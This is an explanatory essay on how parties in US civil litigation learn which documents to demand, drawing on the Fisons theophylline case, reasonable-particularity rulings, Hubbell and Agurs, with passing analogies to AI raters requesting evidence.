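# How a party in a lawsuit learns which documents to demand, and what that teaches AI raters

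## Why can a party not simply demand the documents that matter?

In a civil lawsuit in the United States, most fact-finding happens before trial, in a stage called discovery, when each side can compel information from the other. The parties largely run discovery themselves. Their lawyers send each other written questions and demands, answer or object to them, and go to a judge when they cannot settle a dispute. The side that asks for documents or answers is called the requesting party for that request, and the side that must search for the documents it holds and produce them is the responding party. Each side can be either one, but in a suit between an injured patient and a drug company, the company holds nearly all the documents.

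The tools come from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the federal trial courts. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the part on discovery. Rule 26 lets a party obtain anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, is not privileged (as confidential talks with a lawyer usually are), and is proportional to the needs of the case. It also requires each side to give the other some information at the start without being asked, called initial disclosures. Rule 30 covers depositions, the questioning of witnesses under oath before trial. Each side may take ten without special permission, normally of no more than seven hours each, and may depose an organization through a person it picks to speak for it. Rule 33 lets a party send up to 25 interrogatories, written questions that the other party must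 answer in writing under oath. Rule 34 lets a party demand documents and electronic records if it describes each item or category "with reasonable particularity". Rule 45 covers subpoenas, which compel people outside the lawsuit to testify or hand over documents.

A party cannot simply ask for every document that bears on the case. Rule 34 does not permit a request that loose, and Rule 26 requires judges to weigh the burden of a search against its likely benefit. The responding party also does the searching and initially decides which of its documents fit the request, so the requesting party sees only what the other side produces.

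### What each side must volunteer

Initial disclosures do not solve this problem, though for a few years they came closer to doing so. Under today's Rule 26, a party must name the people, and copy or describe the documents, that it "may use to support its claims or defenses". A drug company that plans to prove it warned doctors must therefore disclose its warnings, but not an internal memo admitting that they were inadequate, because it will never want to use that memo. The main penalty for failing to disclose something is that the party generally may not rely on it later, which does not penalize a party for withholding a document it hoped nobody would see.

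As the advisory committee explained in its notes to *Rule 26*, the 1993 version imposed a broader duty of disclosure, which covered all potentially relevant documents then known to a party, "whether or not supportive of its contentions in the case". The party had to describe the documents' nature and location well enough for its opponents to decide what to examine and how to word their requests, but it did not have to hand them over. The duty reached only disputed facts that the pleadings alleged with particularity, and districts could opt out, so practice soon varied widely across the country. In 2000 the committee restored a single national rule by narrowing the duty, so that a party no longer had to disclose anything, "whether favorable or unfavorable, that it does not intend to use".

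Many lawyers had opposed the 1993 version. In *Sleazy In Seattle*, the legal journalist Stuart Taylor reported two of their worries: that they would have to volunteer damaging evidence on theories their opponents had never thought of, and that they would stop asking their own clients probing questions because they might have to reveal the answers. Taylor was unsympathetic to both. The worry about clients is more serious than he allowed, since a lawyer who avoids asking also cannot correct a client's false answers. But the narrower rule has a drawback too, because a harmful document now generally comes out only if a request covers it.

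### Four kinds of ignorance

A party has to describe a document in order to demand it, but the party may not know that the document exists, what it is called, where it is kept, or what it says. The document may be known by a title, a project name or a term of art that only the responding party's staff use, and the party may not know which department, file or computer holds it. Together, these four gaps make up the knowledge problem.

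A party can know one of these things about a document without knowing the others. A plaintiff can be certain that a company kept safety reports but have no idea which office held them, or can know a report's exact title but none of its findings. Each gap causes a different problem. A party that doesn't know a document exists may never think to ask for it. One that doesn't know its name may choose a word that the other side can interpret to exclude it. Without the location, the party cannot tell whether anyone looked in the right place. Without the content, it will struggle to persuade a judge that the search is worth the money, or to estimate what its own case is worth.

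An AI rater, a model that scores another model's answer, can be in the same position. It sees the answer and whatever evidence the assistant (the model being rated) included, but the assistant may also have search results, files or logs that the rater has not seen. Before the rater can judge how far to believe the answer, it must decide what else to request and describe it.

### The letter in the Intal files

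In January 1986 a two-year-old girl, Jennifer Pollock, had seizures that left her with severe and permanent brain damage. Too much theophylline, the main ingredient of the asthma medicine Somophyllin Oral Liquid, caused the seizures. Her family sued the pediatrician who had prescribed the medicine, James Klicpera, and the manufacturer, Fisons. Klicpera brought his own claim against Fisons for failing to warn him of the drug's risks. Fisons said it had not known that theophylline could be dangerous for children with viral infections.

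Chief Justice James Andersen (1993) described the discovery record at length in *Washington State Physicians Insurance Exchange & Ass'n v. Fisons Corp*. The Washington Supreme Court was applying state rules, but the key rule, on what lawyers certify when they sign a discovery response, was essentially the same as the federal one.

In November 1986 Klicpera's lawyers served four requests for documents. In one, they asked for "any letters sent by your company to physicians concerning theophylline toxicity in children". Fisons had sent such a letter on June 30, 1981, telling a small number of physicians it considered influential about "life-threatening theophylline toxicity" in children with viral infections. Its lawyers answered, "Such letters, if any, regarding Somophyllin Oral Liquid will be produced". Most readers would take that for a yes, but the lawyers had promised only letters about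 the product, and the request was for letters about its ingredient, theophylline.

Fisons later argued that discovery covered only documents in the Somophyllin Oral Liquid files. The 1981 letter was reportedly in the files of Intal, another Fisons asthma drug that competed with Somophyllin. The company's manager of medical communications had assembled a thorough collection of material on the dangers of theophylline and used it to market Intal as the alternative. So some of the best evidence of what Fisons knew about Somophyllin was in the sales material for Intal.

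Other requests came close. The child's lawyers asked for warning letters about Somophyllin, including "Dear Doctor letters". Fisons objected that this was too broad, then promised to produce what was responsive. It eventually argued that the 1981 letter was not an official "Dear Doctor" letter. Taylor reports that the letter opened with "Dear Doctor", but that the company's lawyers called the phrase a term of art for warnings that manufacturers mail to every American physician at the request of the Food and Drug Administration. Klicpera also asked for seminar materials on several subjects, including theophylline, and Fisons answered that it had no such documents about theophylline.

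One request did cover the right files. It sought everything on the company's cromolyn products in the files of six departments; cromolyn is the drug in Intal. Fisons replied that this would include about 85 percent of all the documents in those files, millions of pages, and that cromolyn was not at issue in the case. The objection to volume had some basis, because a party that knows which files to search but not what to look for has to ask for everything in them. Fisons meanwhile sought a protective order, a court order limiting discovery. One of its lawyers swore to having visited the company and picked out the documents reasonably related to the claims, and the company told the court that its regulatory file on Somophyllin held "all or nearly all" of them.

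In January 1989, after nearly three years of discovery, Klicpera settled with the family without having seen the letter. In March 1990, about a month before the scheduled trial, an anonymous source sent a copy to the lawyers suing Fisons. A special master, appointed by the court to supervise discovery, ordered the company to turn over by the next day whatever theophylline documents it had at hand. Fisons produced about 10,000, including a July 1985 memorandum in which Cedric Grigg, the director of medical communications, told a vice president about an "epidemic" of theophylline toxicity. Within weeks, Fisons settled with the family for $6.9 million.

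### What the court made of literally defensible answers

The special master and two trial judges declined to impose sanctions, but the Supreme Court reversed them. Fisons argued that its answers had been correct, not that it had searched for the two documents and failed to find them. It said that the other side had limited discovery to the Somophyllin files, and that the documents promoted a different product. It had produced everything it had agreed or been ordered to produce, it added, and nobody had asked for the documents specifically enough or moved to compel them. It also said that good lawyering in an adversarial process required the responses it gave.

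Andersen rejected all of these arguments. A document warning of serious dangers in a product's primary ingredient is a document regarding that product, no matter where it is filed or what its purpose is. A party that dislikes the scope of a request must object specifically and clearly or ask the court for protection; it may not leave documents out without saying so. The court required neither proof of an intent to hide anything nor an earlier motion to compel, and it refused to judge the lawyers' conduct by what local lawyers usually did. It sent the case back for the trial judge to set the penalty, and Taylor reports that Fisons and its law firm, Bogle & Gates, agreed to pay $325,000.

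Fisons's offense was misleading Klicpera, not resisting his requests. When Klicpera asked whether theophylline can cause brain damage in humans, Fisons objected that "cause" was vague and that "brain" might or might not include the entire central nervous system. Andersen did not condone this, but would not have punished it alone, because some of the objections were legitimate. Such an objection irritates the requesting party, but the party knows that it has no answer. The response about letters to physicians, however, left Klicpera believing that he would get whatever there was.

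Richard Wallis, the managing partner of Bogle & Gates, told Taylor that the firm's lawyers wrote the Somophyllin limitation in November 1986, before they learned of the Intal documents, and that the only question afterwards was whether they had a duty to widen the scope they had already set. Geoffrey Hazard, a Yale professor of legal ethics and one of 14 experts who supported the firm, thought it unreasonable to expect a search of other products' files. But the firm later admitted that its lawyers had known of the letter since March 1987 and of the memorandum since November of that year, so from then on the burden of searching was irrelevant. The lawyers had also never told Klicpera about the limitation.

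It is harder to say how typical this was. William Helsell, who defended the firm and Fisons, told the trial court that a lawyer's duty is to withhold, within the bounds of honesty, "one piece of paper that they don't clearly and specifically ask for". Several of the experts described the conduct as routine, and Taylor feared that they were right. But their testimony supported a defense that depended on the practice looking normal. Court opinions are also a poor guide to how often lawyers withhold documents, because successful withholding goes unrecorded, and there would be no Fisons opinion without the anonymous sender.

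All four kinds of ignorance mattered in the case, but not equally. Klicpera's lawyers did not know that the 1981 letter existed, but they guessed that such letters might, and a request for the category was enough to cover it. Ignorance of name hurt them more. "Theophylline", "Somophyllin" and "Dear Doctor letter" each gave Fisons a word to read narrowly, even though its own package insert and brochures used the names of the drug and the ingredient interchangeably. Ignorance of location probably did the most harm. Nobody outside the company had reason to look for the hazards of Somophyllin in the marketing files of its competitor, and Fisons also avoided identifying the manager of medical communications as someone who knew about those hazards. As for content, Klicpera settled with the family without knowing what the two documents said, and the trial court found that his chances had looked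 poor while his lawyers lacked them.

Andersen observed that the 1981 letter would have come out early in the litigation if Fisons had complied with the request for letters as written. Andersen also said that "we cannot perceive of any request that could have been made" to this company that would have produced the documents, except perhaps one that named the letter itself. Both can be true because the main obstacle was how Fisons interpreted the request, not how it was worded. A party that doesn't know a document exists can still request it by describing a category that includes it. But the responding party interprets that category, and if it doesn't disclose its interpretation, the requesting party cannot tell whether the production is complete.

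Federal Rule 34 now deals with part of this by requiring a party that objects to a request to state whether it is withholding any responsive materials because of the objection. Under that rule, Klicpera would have learned from an honest answer that something was missing, but only if Fisons counted the letter as responsive. If Fisons had persuaded itself that a letter in the Intal files did not "regard" Somophyllin, it could have believed it was being honest when it reported that it was withholding nothing.

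## How precisely must a party describe documents it has never seen?

Klicpera's lawyers asked Fisons for a category of letters without knowing whether any existed. For most of the history of English and American courts, that request would have failed, because a party had to know a good deal about a document before a judge would order anyone to hand it over.

### Fishing bills

The common-law courts, which heard most suits for damages, offered no discovery. A litigant who needed evidence from an opponent had to file a separate request, called a bill of discovery, in a court of equity. The law professor Elizabeth Thornburg writes in *Just Say "No Fishing"* (2006) that the litigant had to describe a document with particularity, and the opponent had to admit having it. Even then, the litigant could get only evidence that supported their own case.

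The word "fishing" first appeared in disputes over that last restriction. In *Buden v. Dore* (1752), two people claimed the same land, and the plaintiff wanted to see the deeds on which the defendant relied. The Lord Chancellor refused, calling the request a "fishing bill", though he would have ordered the defendant to disclose any deeds that showed the plaintiff's title. The request failed because the plaintiff was trying to look into the other side's case, and describing the deeds more precisely would not have helped.

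By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. Winn* (1911), the word also covered guesswork. David Winn had sued Joseph Carpenter and others over a cotton brokerage deal, and the trial court ordered the defendants to open all their books and papers on Winn's business for 1905 and 1906. They refused and lost by default. Justice Horace Lurton reversed, mainly because a 1789 statute let courts order production "in the trial", which he took to mean at the trial and not before it. He also reasoned that the statute tied production to the rules of equity, under which courts dismissed any bill that rested on "suspicion, surmise, or vague guesses". He quoted an 1853 opinion that required the applicant to show that the paper existed and that the other side controlled it, and an older one that also required evidence of what the paper said. Under these rules, a court could refuse a request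 because the applicant couldn't show that a paper existed, who controlled it or what it said.

Subrin (1998), in *Fishing Expeditions Allowed*, reports that lawyers who wanted to limit discovery had long believed that a party who learned the opponent's version of the facts would fit perjured testimony around it. There was also a broader distaste for making anyone help an adversary prepare. Edson Sunderland, who began drafting the federal discovery rules in 1935, had answered the perjury argument in 1932 by arguing that secrecy before trial allowed false claims and defenses to thrive. Both sides were worried about liars, but neither had much evidence about which system produced more of them. Sunderland thought that only experience, not logic, would overcome what he called a "traditional and powerful taboo".

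### The fight over "designated" documents

The federal rules of 1938 allowed far more discovery, but the original Rule 34 still restricted demands for documents. A party had to apply to a judge and show good cause, and the judge could then order the other side to produce "designated" documents that contained material evidence. In *Kenealy v. Texas Co*, an early decision, the court thought this language hardly needed interpreting and took it to mean documents that someone could identify with a reasonable degree of particularity. In *Heiner v. North American Coal Corp*, Judge Gibson called Rule 34 "more rigid" than the rules on depositions and interrogatories.

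Most courts concluded that a party had to identify each document it wanted. Some put this as a practical test, under which the responding party should be able to go to its files, pull out the paper and say, "Here it is." A party that couldn't be so exact had to work in two steps. It would first use depositions or interrogatories to ask what documents existed, who had them and where, and then return to the judge with a list. (Rule 26 expressly allowed those questions at the time, and although its text no longer mentions them, the advisory committee wrote in 2015 that parties may still ask.)

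This has some merit. Unlike a request for everything on a subject, a list lets the responding party know exactly when it has finished and lets a judge check compliance item by item.

The federal court in Manhattan gave up the two-step practice in *United States v. United States Alkali Export Ass'n, Inc* (1946). The government had accused producers of alkalis, a group of industrial chemicals, of restraining trade, and it wanted documents from 11 members of their export association. The companies objected that the government had not designated any documents. Judge Rifkind, who had applied the strict rule in an earlier case, said he was abandoning it. His best argument was that a party that doesn't know which documents exist has to describe them by category with or without the extra step of an interrogatory or deposition, so it may as well do so in the request.

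Rifkind also relied on a report that the advisory committee had issued that June. The committee had heard complaints that some judges were demanding "great and impracticable specificity", and it replied that the Supreme Court had settled the matter in *Brown v. United States* (1928). A grand jury had demanded all the letters and telegrams exchanged between a manufacturers' association and its members over nearly two and a half years on topics listed from (a) to (r), including production costs and profit margins. The Court upheld the demand because it specified the subjects of the documents "with reasonable particularity". When the phrase that now governs Rule 34 first entered the argument, it therefore described how precisely a demand named its subjects and didn't require it to identify individual letters.

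Rifkind then granted five of the government's eight requests, including two for all letters, memoranda, reports and minute books on 17 fields of inquiry such as imports, exports and pricing, but he excluded anything from before 1923, the year before the alleged violations began. He refused the other three. In one, the government had asked for "such records, documents, or lists" as would show where the companies' plants and records were. In the others, it wanted to know which of their directors and employees had served the association, and it wanted figures on production and sales. The government expected the companies to draw up lists if they had none, but Rifkind held that Rule 34 covers only documents that already exist. He told the government to use interrogatories and depositions to get the rest of the information.

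A party could therefore demand documents by subject without knowing whether they existed. But to learn where the records were, or who had worked on the matter, it had to ask a question rather than demand a document.

Trans-Pacific, a small airline, took the argument further in *Hawaiian Airlines, Ltd. v. Trans-Pac. Airlines, Ltd* (1948). It had brought an antitrust claim against Hawaiian Airlines and Inter-Island, a steamship company that held stock in Hawaiian, and it asked for 19 categories of documents, some going back to 1929. The Supreme Court had already said in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) that the "time-honored cry of 'fishing expedition'" could no longer stop a party from inquiring into its opponent's facts. The two companies conceded this but argued that the request was unfair. They said Trans-Pacific could use the other discovery tools to find out exactly what it wanted and then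 identify each document in a new request, and that it was already deposing the president of both companies.

Judge McLaughlin knew about that deposition because Hawaiian and Inter-Island had asked him to end or limit it. They were telling him that Trans-Pacific should learn about their files by questioning witnesses, while they tried to stop it from questioning the most important one. After reading the transcript, he remarked that it showed how "a nice theory can be at odds with reality". The two-step practice assumes that witnesses will describe the files willingly and well, but a party with something to hide has good reason to prevent that. McLaughlin refused to make Trans-Pacific try other discovery devices first, "perhaps futilely", and accepted its categories.

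He did narrow the requests. Trans-Pacific had asked for all written communications between the two companies over nearly 20 years, and he limited this to communications about the transport business and competition in it. He also excluded routine shipping contracts but kept special or exclusive ones.

Neither ruling bound other courts. Both judges thought a liberal reading especially suitable in antitrust cases, where the plaintiff alleges dealings that the defendants had reason to hide. But Rifkind's argument about categories does not depend on conspiracy, so it applies just as well to a patient who sues a drug company.

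### A standard that depends on what the party can know

Rule 34 took roughly its present form in 1970. According to an outline of the amendments published by the U.S. Courts, they eliminated the requirements for a court order and a showing of good cause, so that parties could send requests directly to each other. The new text required a party to describe "each item or category" with reasonable particularity. Today's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* still use the word "designated", but they allow a party to describe documents by category.

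Nobody has defined reasonable particularity in a way that decides cases by itself. The fullest recent guide is The Sedona Conference's *Primer on Crafting eDiscovery Requests with "Reasonable Particularity"* (2022), written by a working group of lawyers for a legal research institute. It relies on the federal practice treatise by Charles Alan Wright, Arthur Miller and others, who treat the standard as relative to how much the requesting party knows about the documents. They write that a general description should be enough if the party cannot give a more exact one and the responding party "will have no difficulty in understanding what is wanted".

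The Sedona Conference compares an employee who sues an employer with a consumer who sues a manufacturer. The employee has worked with the company's records and may know which system logs working hours, what people call the monthly report and which manager signs it. The consumer has only bought a product and can't be expected to know what documents the manufacturer keeps, what it calls them or how it stores them. A judge might therefore accept a general request for complaint records from the consumer but tell the employee to name the system.

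That can look unfair to the company, which faces the same search whoever asks. The usual answer is that particularity concerns only whether the company can identify what the party wants, while Rule 26 separately addresses how much work a search may impose. Two rulings that the Sedona Conference cites depended on whether the request made clear what the party wanted. In *Mallinckrodt Chemical Works v. Goldman, Sachs & Co.* (1973), the plaintiffs asked for all documents that the bank had submitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission in its investigation of the Penn Central Company's collapse. The judge granted this large request. The plaintiffs did not have to know what was in the submission, because the bank could identify what it had sent. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1976), IBM asked government agencies for all documents relating to the "employment" of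 any of the witnesses. Read literally, the request covered every piece of paper in the agency that mentioned a witness. The judge concluded that IBM must have wanted less than that but had not said what, so the request was not reasonably particular.

The plaintiffs in *Mallinckrodt* defined their category by an event, the submission of papers to the Commission. A party can often do that without knowing anything about the documents themselves. Klicpera's request for letters to physicians about theophylline toxicity in children was similar. It specified the type of document, the sender, the recipients and the subject, and would satisfy any of these formulations. Reasonable particularity protects a responding party that honestly cannot tell what its opponent wants, but Fisons knew what Klicpera was asking for.

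Public-records law also makes allowance for people who don't know what the records they want are called. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but the requester must reasonably describe them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *Bader Fam. Found. v. EEOC* (2025), the judge recognized that requesters often don't know an agency's terminology, and that this is often why they are asking. A request under the Act still fails if the agency can't work out which records the requester means, or if finding and processing them would take unreasonable effort.

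A party may be vague only about what it cannot find out. The Sedona Conference tells lawyers to question their own clients and read the opponent's website, marketing materials and government filings before drafting requests, and to ask opposing counsel which systems hold what. A lawyer who sends the same template in every case has no claim to leniency, because the other side's secrecy isn't what made the template vague.

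### Requests that fail

Clarity and burden are separate in theory, but courts often treat them as one question. In the Tenth Circuit's *Regan-Touhy v. Walgreen Co* (2008), the plaintiff said that a pharmacy employee had looked up her records and shared them with others. She demanded the employee's entire personnel file, all communications between the employee and Walgreen, and all documents that mentioned or related in any way to the employee, herself or the litigation. The trial judge refused to compel production, and Judge Neil Gorsuch affirmed. According to the Sedona Conference's primer, he called the duty to be particular a "modest" obligation that comes with broad rights of discovery. At a minimum, a request must "apprise a person of ordinary intelligence what documents are required" and let the court determine whether the other side has produced them.

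The result fits the relative standard. This plaintiff knew whom she suspected, what that person had allegedly done and whose records were involved. Gorsuch noted that she could have focused on whether Walgreen had disciplined the employee for the disclosure. The Tenth Circuit also upheld the judgment Walgreen had won without a trial, because her circumstantial evidence did not show that the employee had opened and disclosed her records. It held that Walgreen had answered most of her requests adequately, so better drafting might not have changed anything, although a party that loses in this way does not find out whether it would have.

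The second part of Gorsuch's test is hard to meet when a request covers a category of documents rather than a specific one. A judge can easily determine whether a company has produced its 2015 contract with a named supplier. But if the request is for documents about the risks of a drug, the judge sees only what the company produced, not the files it was taken from, and can't easily tell whether anything is missing, even if the category is perfectly clear.

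A lawyer who asks for too much may also be sanctioned. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer who signs a discovery request certifies that it is consistent with the rules and not unreasonable or unduly burdensome. In *Effyis, Inc. v. Kelly* (2020), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, lawyers for the defendant, Darren Kelly, had served 98 requests, each beginning with "any and all", along with a definition of "document" more than a page long. They said the requests covered only the period of Kelly's employment, but Judge Robert Cleland found no such limit in the text. A magistrate judge, Elizabeth Stafford, had agreed that the requests broke the rule but recommended no penalty, partly because the plaintiffs had never formally objected. Cleland held that a court must impose a sanction once it finds a violation.

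The plaintiffs wanted $70,000 in lawyers' fees, but Cleland gave them only $6,000. He based this on what a motion for a protective order, which they never made, would have cost them, estimating 40 hours of an associate's time at $150 an hour. They asked for sanctions only after winning the case. An award this small deters a lawyer from sending 98 boilerplate requests, but it is hardly enough to deter one who thinks a broad request might turn up something valuable.

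Magistrate Judge Elizabeth A. Stafford now cites *Effyis* in her practice guidelines, which warn lawyers against "any and all" requests and against making the other side play "a subjective guessing game". Some judges will rewrite a bad request. In 2025, the federal district court in Colorado limited a doctor's requests about colleagues to surgeons and anesthesiologists who had worked at the medical center during the relevant years. In *Cheatham v. Mayorkas* (2022), however, the plaintiff asked for "the entire employee file" of four named people, and the judge declined to redraft the request, noting that courts sometimes do so but have no obligation to.

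Thornburg distrusts the old term "fishing expedition," which survives in many of these disputes. She found that judges had gone back to condemning such expeditions despite *Hickman*, that they overwhelmingly used the term for plaintiffs, and that it let them skip the real questions of cost and harassment. Stafford's "guessing game" is the better term because it describes a problem a lawyer can fix, namely that the reader of the request can't tell which documents it covers.

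### Rewriting a request

Cleland singled out request 70, in which Kelly's lawyers asked for any and all documents that "reflect or relate to any meetings" the plaintiffs, their employees or their agents had held with Kelly. Kelly had attended those meetings, so he knew roughly when they took place, who else was there and what they talked about, but his lawyers used none of those details.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Kelly's claim had concerned a bonus that two managers, Lee and Ortiz, promised him in the spring of 2018 and that the company refused to pay in December. His lawyers could have written:

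> Notes, minutes, agendas and calendar entries that Lee or Ortiz made for their meetings with Darren Kelly between March 1 and May 31, 2018, at which they discussed his bonus.

Anyone at the company could apply this to a given document and reach the same answer as Kelly's lawyers. It has a cost, though. If the finance director wrote a memo in July recording that Lee had promised the money, the request would miss it, and Kelly has no way of knowing that the memo exists. His lawyers would need to add a second request:

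> Documents created by any person between March 1 and December 31, 2018, that record, approve or dispute a promise to pay Darren Kelly a bonus for 2018.

This request omits the author and type of document because Kelly doesn't know them, but it is exact about the subject, which he does know. In practice, the relative standard means that a party should be as specific as its knowledge allows. A request for "any and all documents relating to any meetings" falls short because it is general in every respect.

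The Sedona Conference also suggests sending a few narrow requests early and using the answers to write better ones. In a suit over a defective part, for example, an expert might use the design drawings to decide what to ask for next. For some facts, it recommends asking only for documents "sufficient to show" them. That works for a sales total or an organization chart, where one good document is enough. But the responding party chooses which documents to produce, so this kind of request is a poor way to look for an embarrassing memo.

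### When the answer reveals that the documents exist

Rule 34 doesn't require a party to prove that it knew a document existed before requesting it. In criminal investigations, though, whether the government had that knowledge can decide a case.

Webster Hubbell, an Arkansas lawyer, pleaded guilty to mail fraud and tax evasion in 1994 and promised to cooperate with the Independent Counsel, the prosecutor investigating the Whitewater land company. In October 1996, while Hubbell was in prison, the prosecutor served him with a subpoena for 11 categories of documents. One covered any document that referred or related to any direct or indirect source of money for Hubbell, his wife or his children since the start of 1993. Hubbell invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to be a witness against himself. The prosecutor then obtained an order that gave Hubbell immunity and compelled him to respond, and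 he handed over 13,120 pages. The prosecutor used those pages to build a new tax and fraud case unrelated to the original inquiry. The trial judge called the subpoena "the quintessential fishing expedition" and dismissed the charges.

In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), Justice John Paul Stevens of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the charges could not stand. The Fifth Amendment did not protect the papers' contents, because nobody had forced Hubbell to write them. But by handing them over, he had told the government that they existed, that he had them and that they were authentic. With categories this broad, Stevens wrote, collecting the documents was "tantamount to answering a series of interrogatories" about which documents existed and where they were. Hubbell had to use his own mind to decide which papers fit the categories, and Stevens compared this to telling someone the combination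 of a safe rather than surrendering a key.

The government replied that any businessman has financial and tax records, so Hubbell had told it nothing new. It relied on *Fisher v. United States* (1976), where tax investigators already knew that the taxpayers' lawyers had certain accountants' working papers, and the accountants could confirm this. The papers' existence was a "foregone conclusion", and producing them added almost nothing to what the government knew. Stevens found no such knowledge in Hubbell's case, and a general expectation that people in business keep records was not enough. The appeals court had asked whether the prosecutor could show "with reasonable particularity" that he already knew the documents existed and that Hubbell had them, and the prosecutor had conceded that he could not.

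Rule 34 uses the same words, but it requires a civil litigant only to describe a category clearly enough for the other side to recognize what belongs in it. The prosecutor had done that well enough to get 13,120 pages, but he also needed to know independently that those pages existed, and he did not. The Constitution required this knowledge only because he wanted to use the results against the person who had supplied the pages.

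*Hubbell* also complicates Rifkind's 1946 distinction between demanding documents and asking questions. A broad demand for documents also asks a question, which the responding party answers by choosing what to hand over. Such a demand can help someone who knows very little, but how much it helps depends on how honestly the other side chooses. Hubbell had to select the documents under a court order and then testify before the grand jury about whether he had produced everything. Stevens stressed that the government got its evidence only through Hubbell's "truthful reply". Fisons's opponents got nothing when the company answered a much narrower request.

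### When nobody knows to ask

Even a broad request assumes that the party has some idea of what to look for. In *United States v. Agurs* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a defendant who had none. Agurs had stabbed James Sewell to death in a motel room in 1971. Her lawyer argued that Sewell had attacked her first, but the jury convicted her of second-degree murder. Three months later, her lawyer learned that Sewell had pleaded guilty to assault and carrying a deadly weapon in 1963, and to carrying a deadly weapon again in 1971. Both weapons were apparently knives. The prosecutor had not disclosed Sewell's record, and the defense had not asked for it.

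Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose important evidence that favors the defendant, under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Brady's lawyer had specifically requested an accomplice's statements, and Stevens, writing for the Court in *Agurs*, thought that ignoring a request like that was "seldom, if ever, excusable". But defense lawyers often don't know that favorable evidence exists, so they may ask for nothing, or for "anything exculpatory". Stevens treated these two situations alike because so general a request "gives the prosecutor no better notice than if no request is made". If evidence clearly supports a claim of innocence, the prosecutor should recognize that from the evidence itself and must disclose it even if nobody asks.

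This solution to the knowledge problem differs from anything in Rule 34. A defendant can't describe evidence they don't suspect exists, so the Court put the burden on the side that could see it. That burden doesn't depend on the prosecutor's state of mind. A prosecutor whose file contains evidence highly favorable to the defendant is presumed to recognize its importance, even after overlooking it.

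But the duty was narrow, and Agurs lost. Stevens rejected any constitutional right to see the prosecutor's whole file. If the defense had made no specific request, a failure to disclose violated the Constitution only if the missing evidence created a reasonable doubt that did not otherwise exist. The trial judge had considered Sewell's record with the rest of the evidence and remained convinced of Agurs's guilt. The jury already knew that Sewell was carrying two knives, and he had several deep wounds while Agurs had no cuts or bruises. A law review comment published that year, *Prosecutor's Duty to Disclose Reconsidered*, called the standard harsh. In 1985 the Court replaced it with a single test that applies whether or not the defense has requested the evidence.

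The weakness of such a duty is that the prosecutor must apply it alone, before trial, to evidence the defense has never seen. Stevens advised prosecutors to disclose in doubtful cases, because nobody can reliably predict before trial how much an item will matter. But when a prosecutor wrongly decides that an item is unimportant, usually nobody objects. Agurs's lawyer learned of Sewell's record by chance, much as Klicpera's lawyer happened to receive a letter in the mail.

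## How do written questions and custodian interviews locate people and records?

Klicpera's lawyers learned about the 1981 letter from an anonymous sender, which no party can plan on. Before demanding documents, a party can ask its opponent to describe the files and to say who worked on the subject, which systems they used, and what reports they wrote. Judge Rifkind told the government to do this in 1946, after he refused to let it use a document request to find out where the alkali companies kept their records.

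### Twenty-five questions under oath

The main tool is the interrogatory, a written question to another party in the lawsuit. Rule 33 allows 25 of them, and a judge can count a question with unrelated parts as several. To send more, a party needs the other side's agreement or the court's permission. The responding party normally has 30 days to answer each question separately and fully under oath, or to object and give its reasons. A company answers through an officer or agent, who must supply the information available to the company, not just what they personally remember. A company that later learns an answer was materially wrong or incomplete must correct it.

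Rule 33 also lets a company answer a question by pointing to its business records, if the requesting party could work out the answer from them about as easily as the company could. The company must identify the records in enough detail for the requesting party to find them, so a vague reference to the thousands of pages already produced isn't enough. This option suits a question about how many bottles of a medicine the company shipped each month, but not one about who knew of a danger, because only the company can ask its employees. A proper answer can still help with mapping, since the company has to say which records it means and where they are.

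The Sedona Conference points out that the rules limit the number of interrogatories but not the number of document requests, so a lawyer has good reason to save interrogatories for facts that no single document is likely to contain. The table below is based on an imagined modern version of the Fisons case, in which a physician sues a drug company in federal court for concealing the dangers of theophylline. The answers are invented.

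| Question | Answer | What the physician can ask for next |
|---|---|---|
| Name each person who has collected or reviewed information on the risks of theophylline since 2018, whatever product they worked on, and give their job title and department. | A safety physician, and a marketing manager for a competing asthma drug | Documents on the risks of theophylline in the marketing manager's files |
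| List each database, shared drive, email account and chat service that those people used for this work, with the dates of use. | A safety database, a marketing drive, company email and, until 2021, a chat service | Entries in the safety database about children, and the chats from before 2021 |
| List each regular report on side effects, with its title, its recipients and how often the company issues it. | A "quarterly signal summary" that goes to nine people | Every quarterly signal summary since 2018, and the recipients' comments on it |
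| List the abbreviations and project names that staff use for theophylline. | "TPH" and "Project Heron" | A new search of the same files for those two terms |
| For any of these records that no longer exist, state when and why the company disposed of them. | The chat service erased messages after 90 days | Copies on backups, or on the phones of people who took part |

The wording of the question about people matters most, because a question about everyone who worked on the product would let a company leave out someone like the Fisons manager with the Intal files. This one is about the ingredient, expressly includes staff who worked on other products, and covers people whom the initial disclosures leave out.

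None of these answers reveals what a document says. The physician could ask what the company knew about the danger and when, but the company's lawyers would word the reply with the trial in mind. They have less freedom with the name of a database or the title of a report, and a false answer about either is easier to expose. They can still leave someone out by reading "reviewed" narrowly. The physician's lawyer can't challenge that on the spot, as they could with a witness in person, and may have to use another of the 25 questions to try again.

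### Asking for one good document

A company may already have an organization chart or a list of its databases. To get it, the physician can send "sufficient to show" requests:

> Documents sufficient to show who worked in drug safety and in asthma marketing between 2018 and 2023, and to whom each of them reported.

> Documents sufficient to show the name, purpose and dates of use of each database that has held reports of side effects.

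These requests are a small burden on both sides, because the company doesn't have to search anyone's email and the physician doesn't use up any interrogatories. The Sedona Conference advises asking only for the part of the organization that matters to the dispute. In a contract case, that might be the people who negotiated, performed and broke the contract, and their supervisors. It also says the documents should be an unbiased selection.

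As Rifkind held, though, a document request covers only documents that exist. If the company has never listed its databases, it doesn't have to make a list for the physician, who must use an interrogatory instead. An organization chart also shows only people's official jobs. Fisons's chart would have shown a manager of medical communications, but probably not that this manager had the company's best collection on the dangers of theophylline. The physician needs the chart to see which departments exist, and the interrogatory to find out who in them worked on the subject.

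### Maps that a court requires

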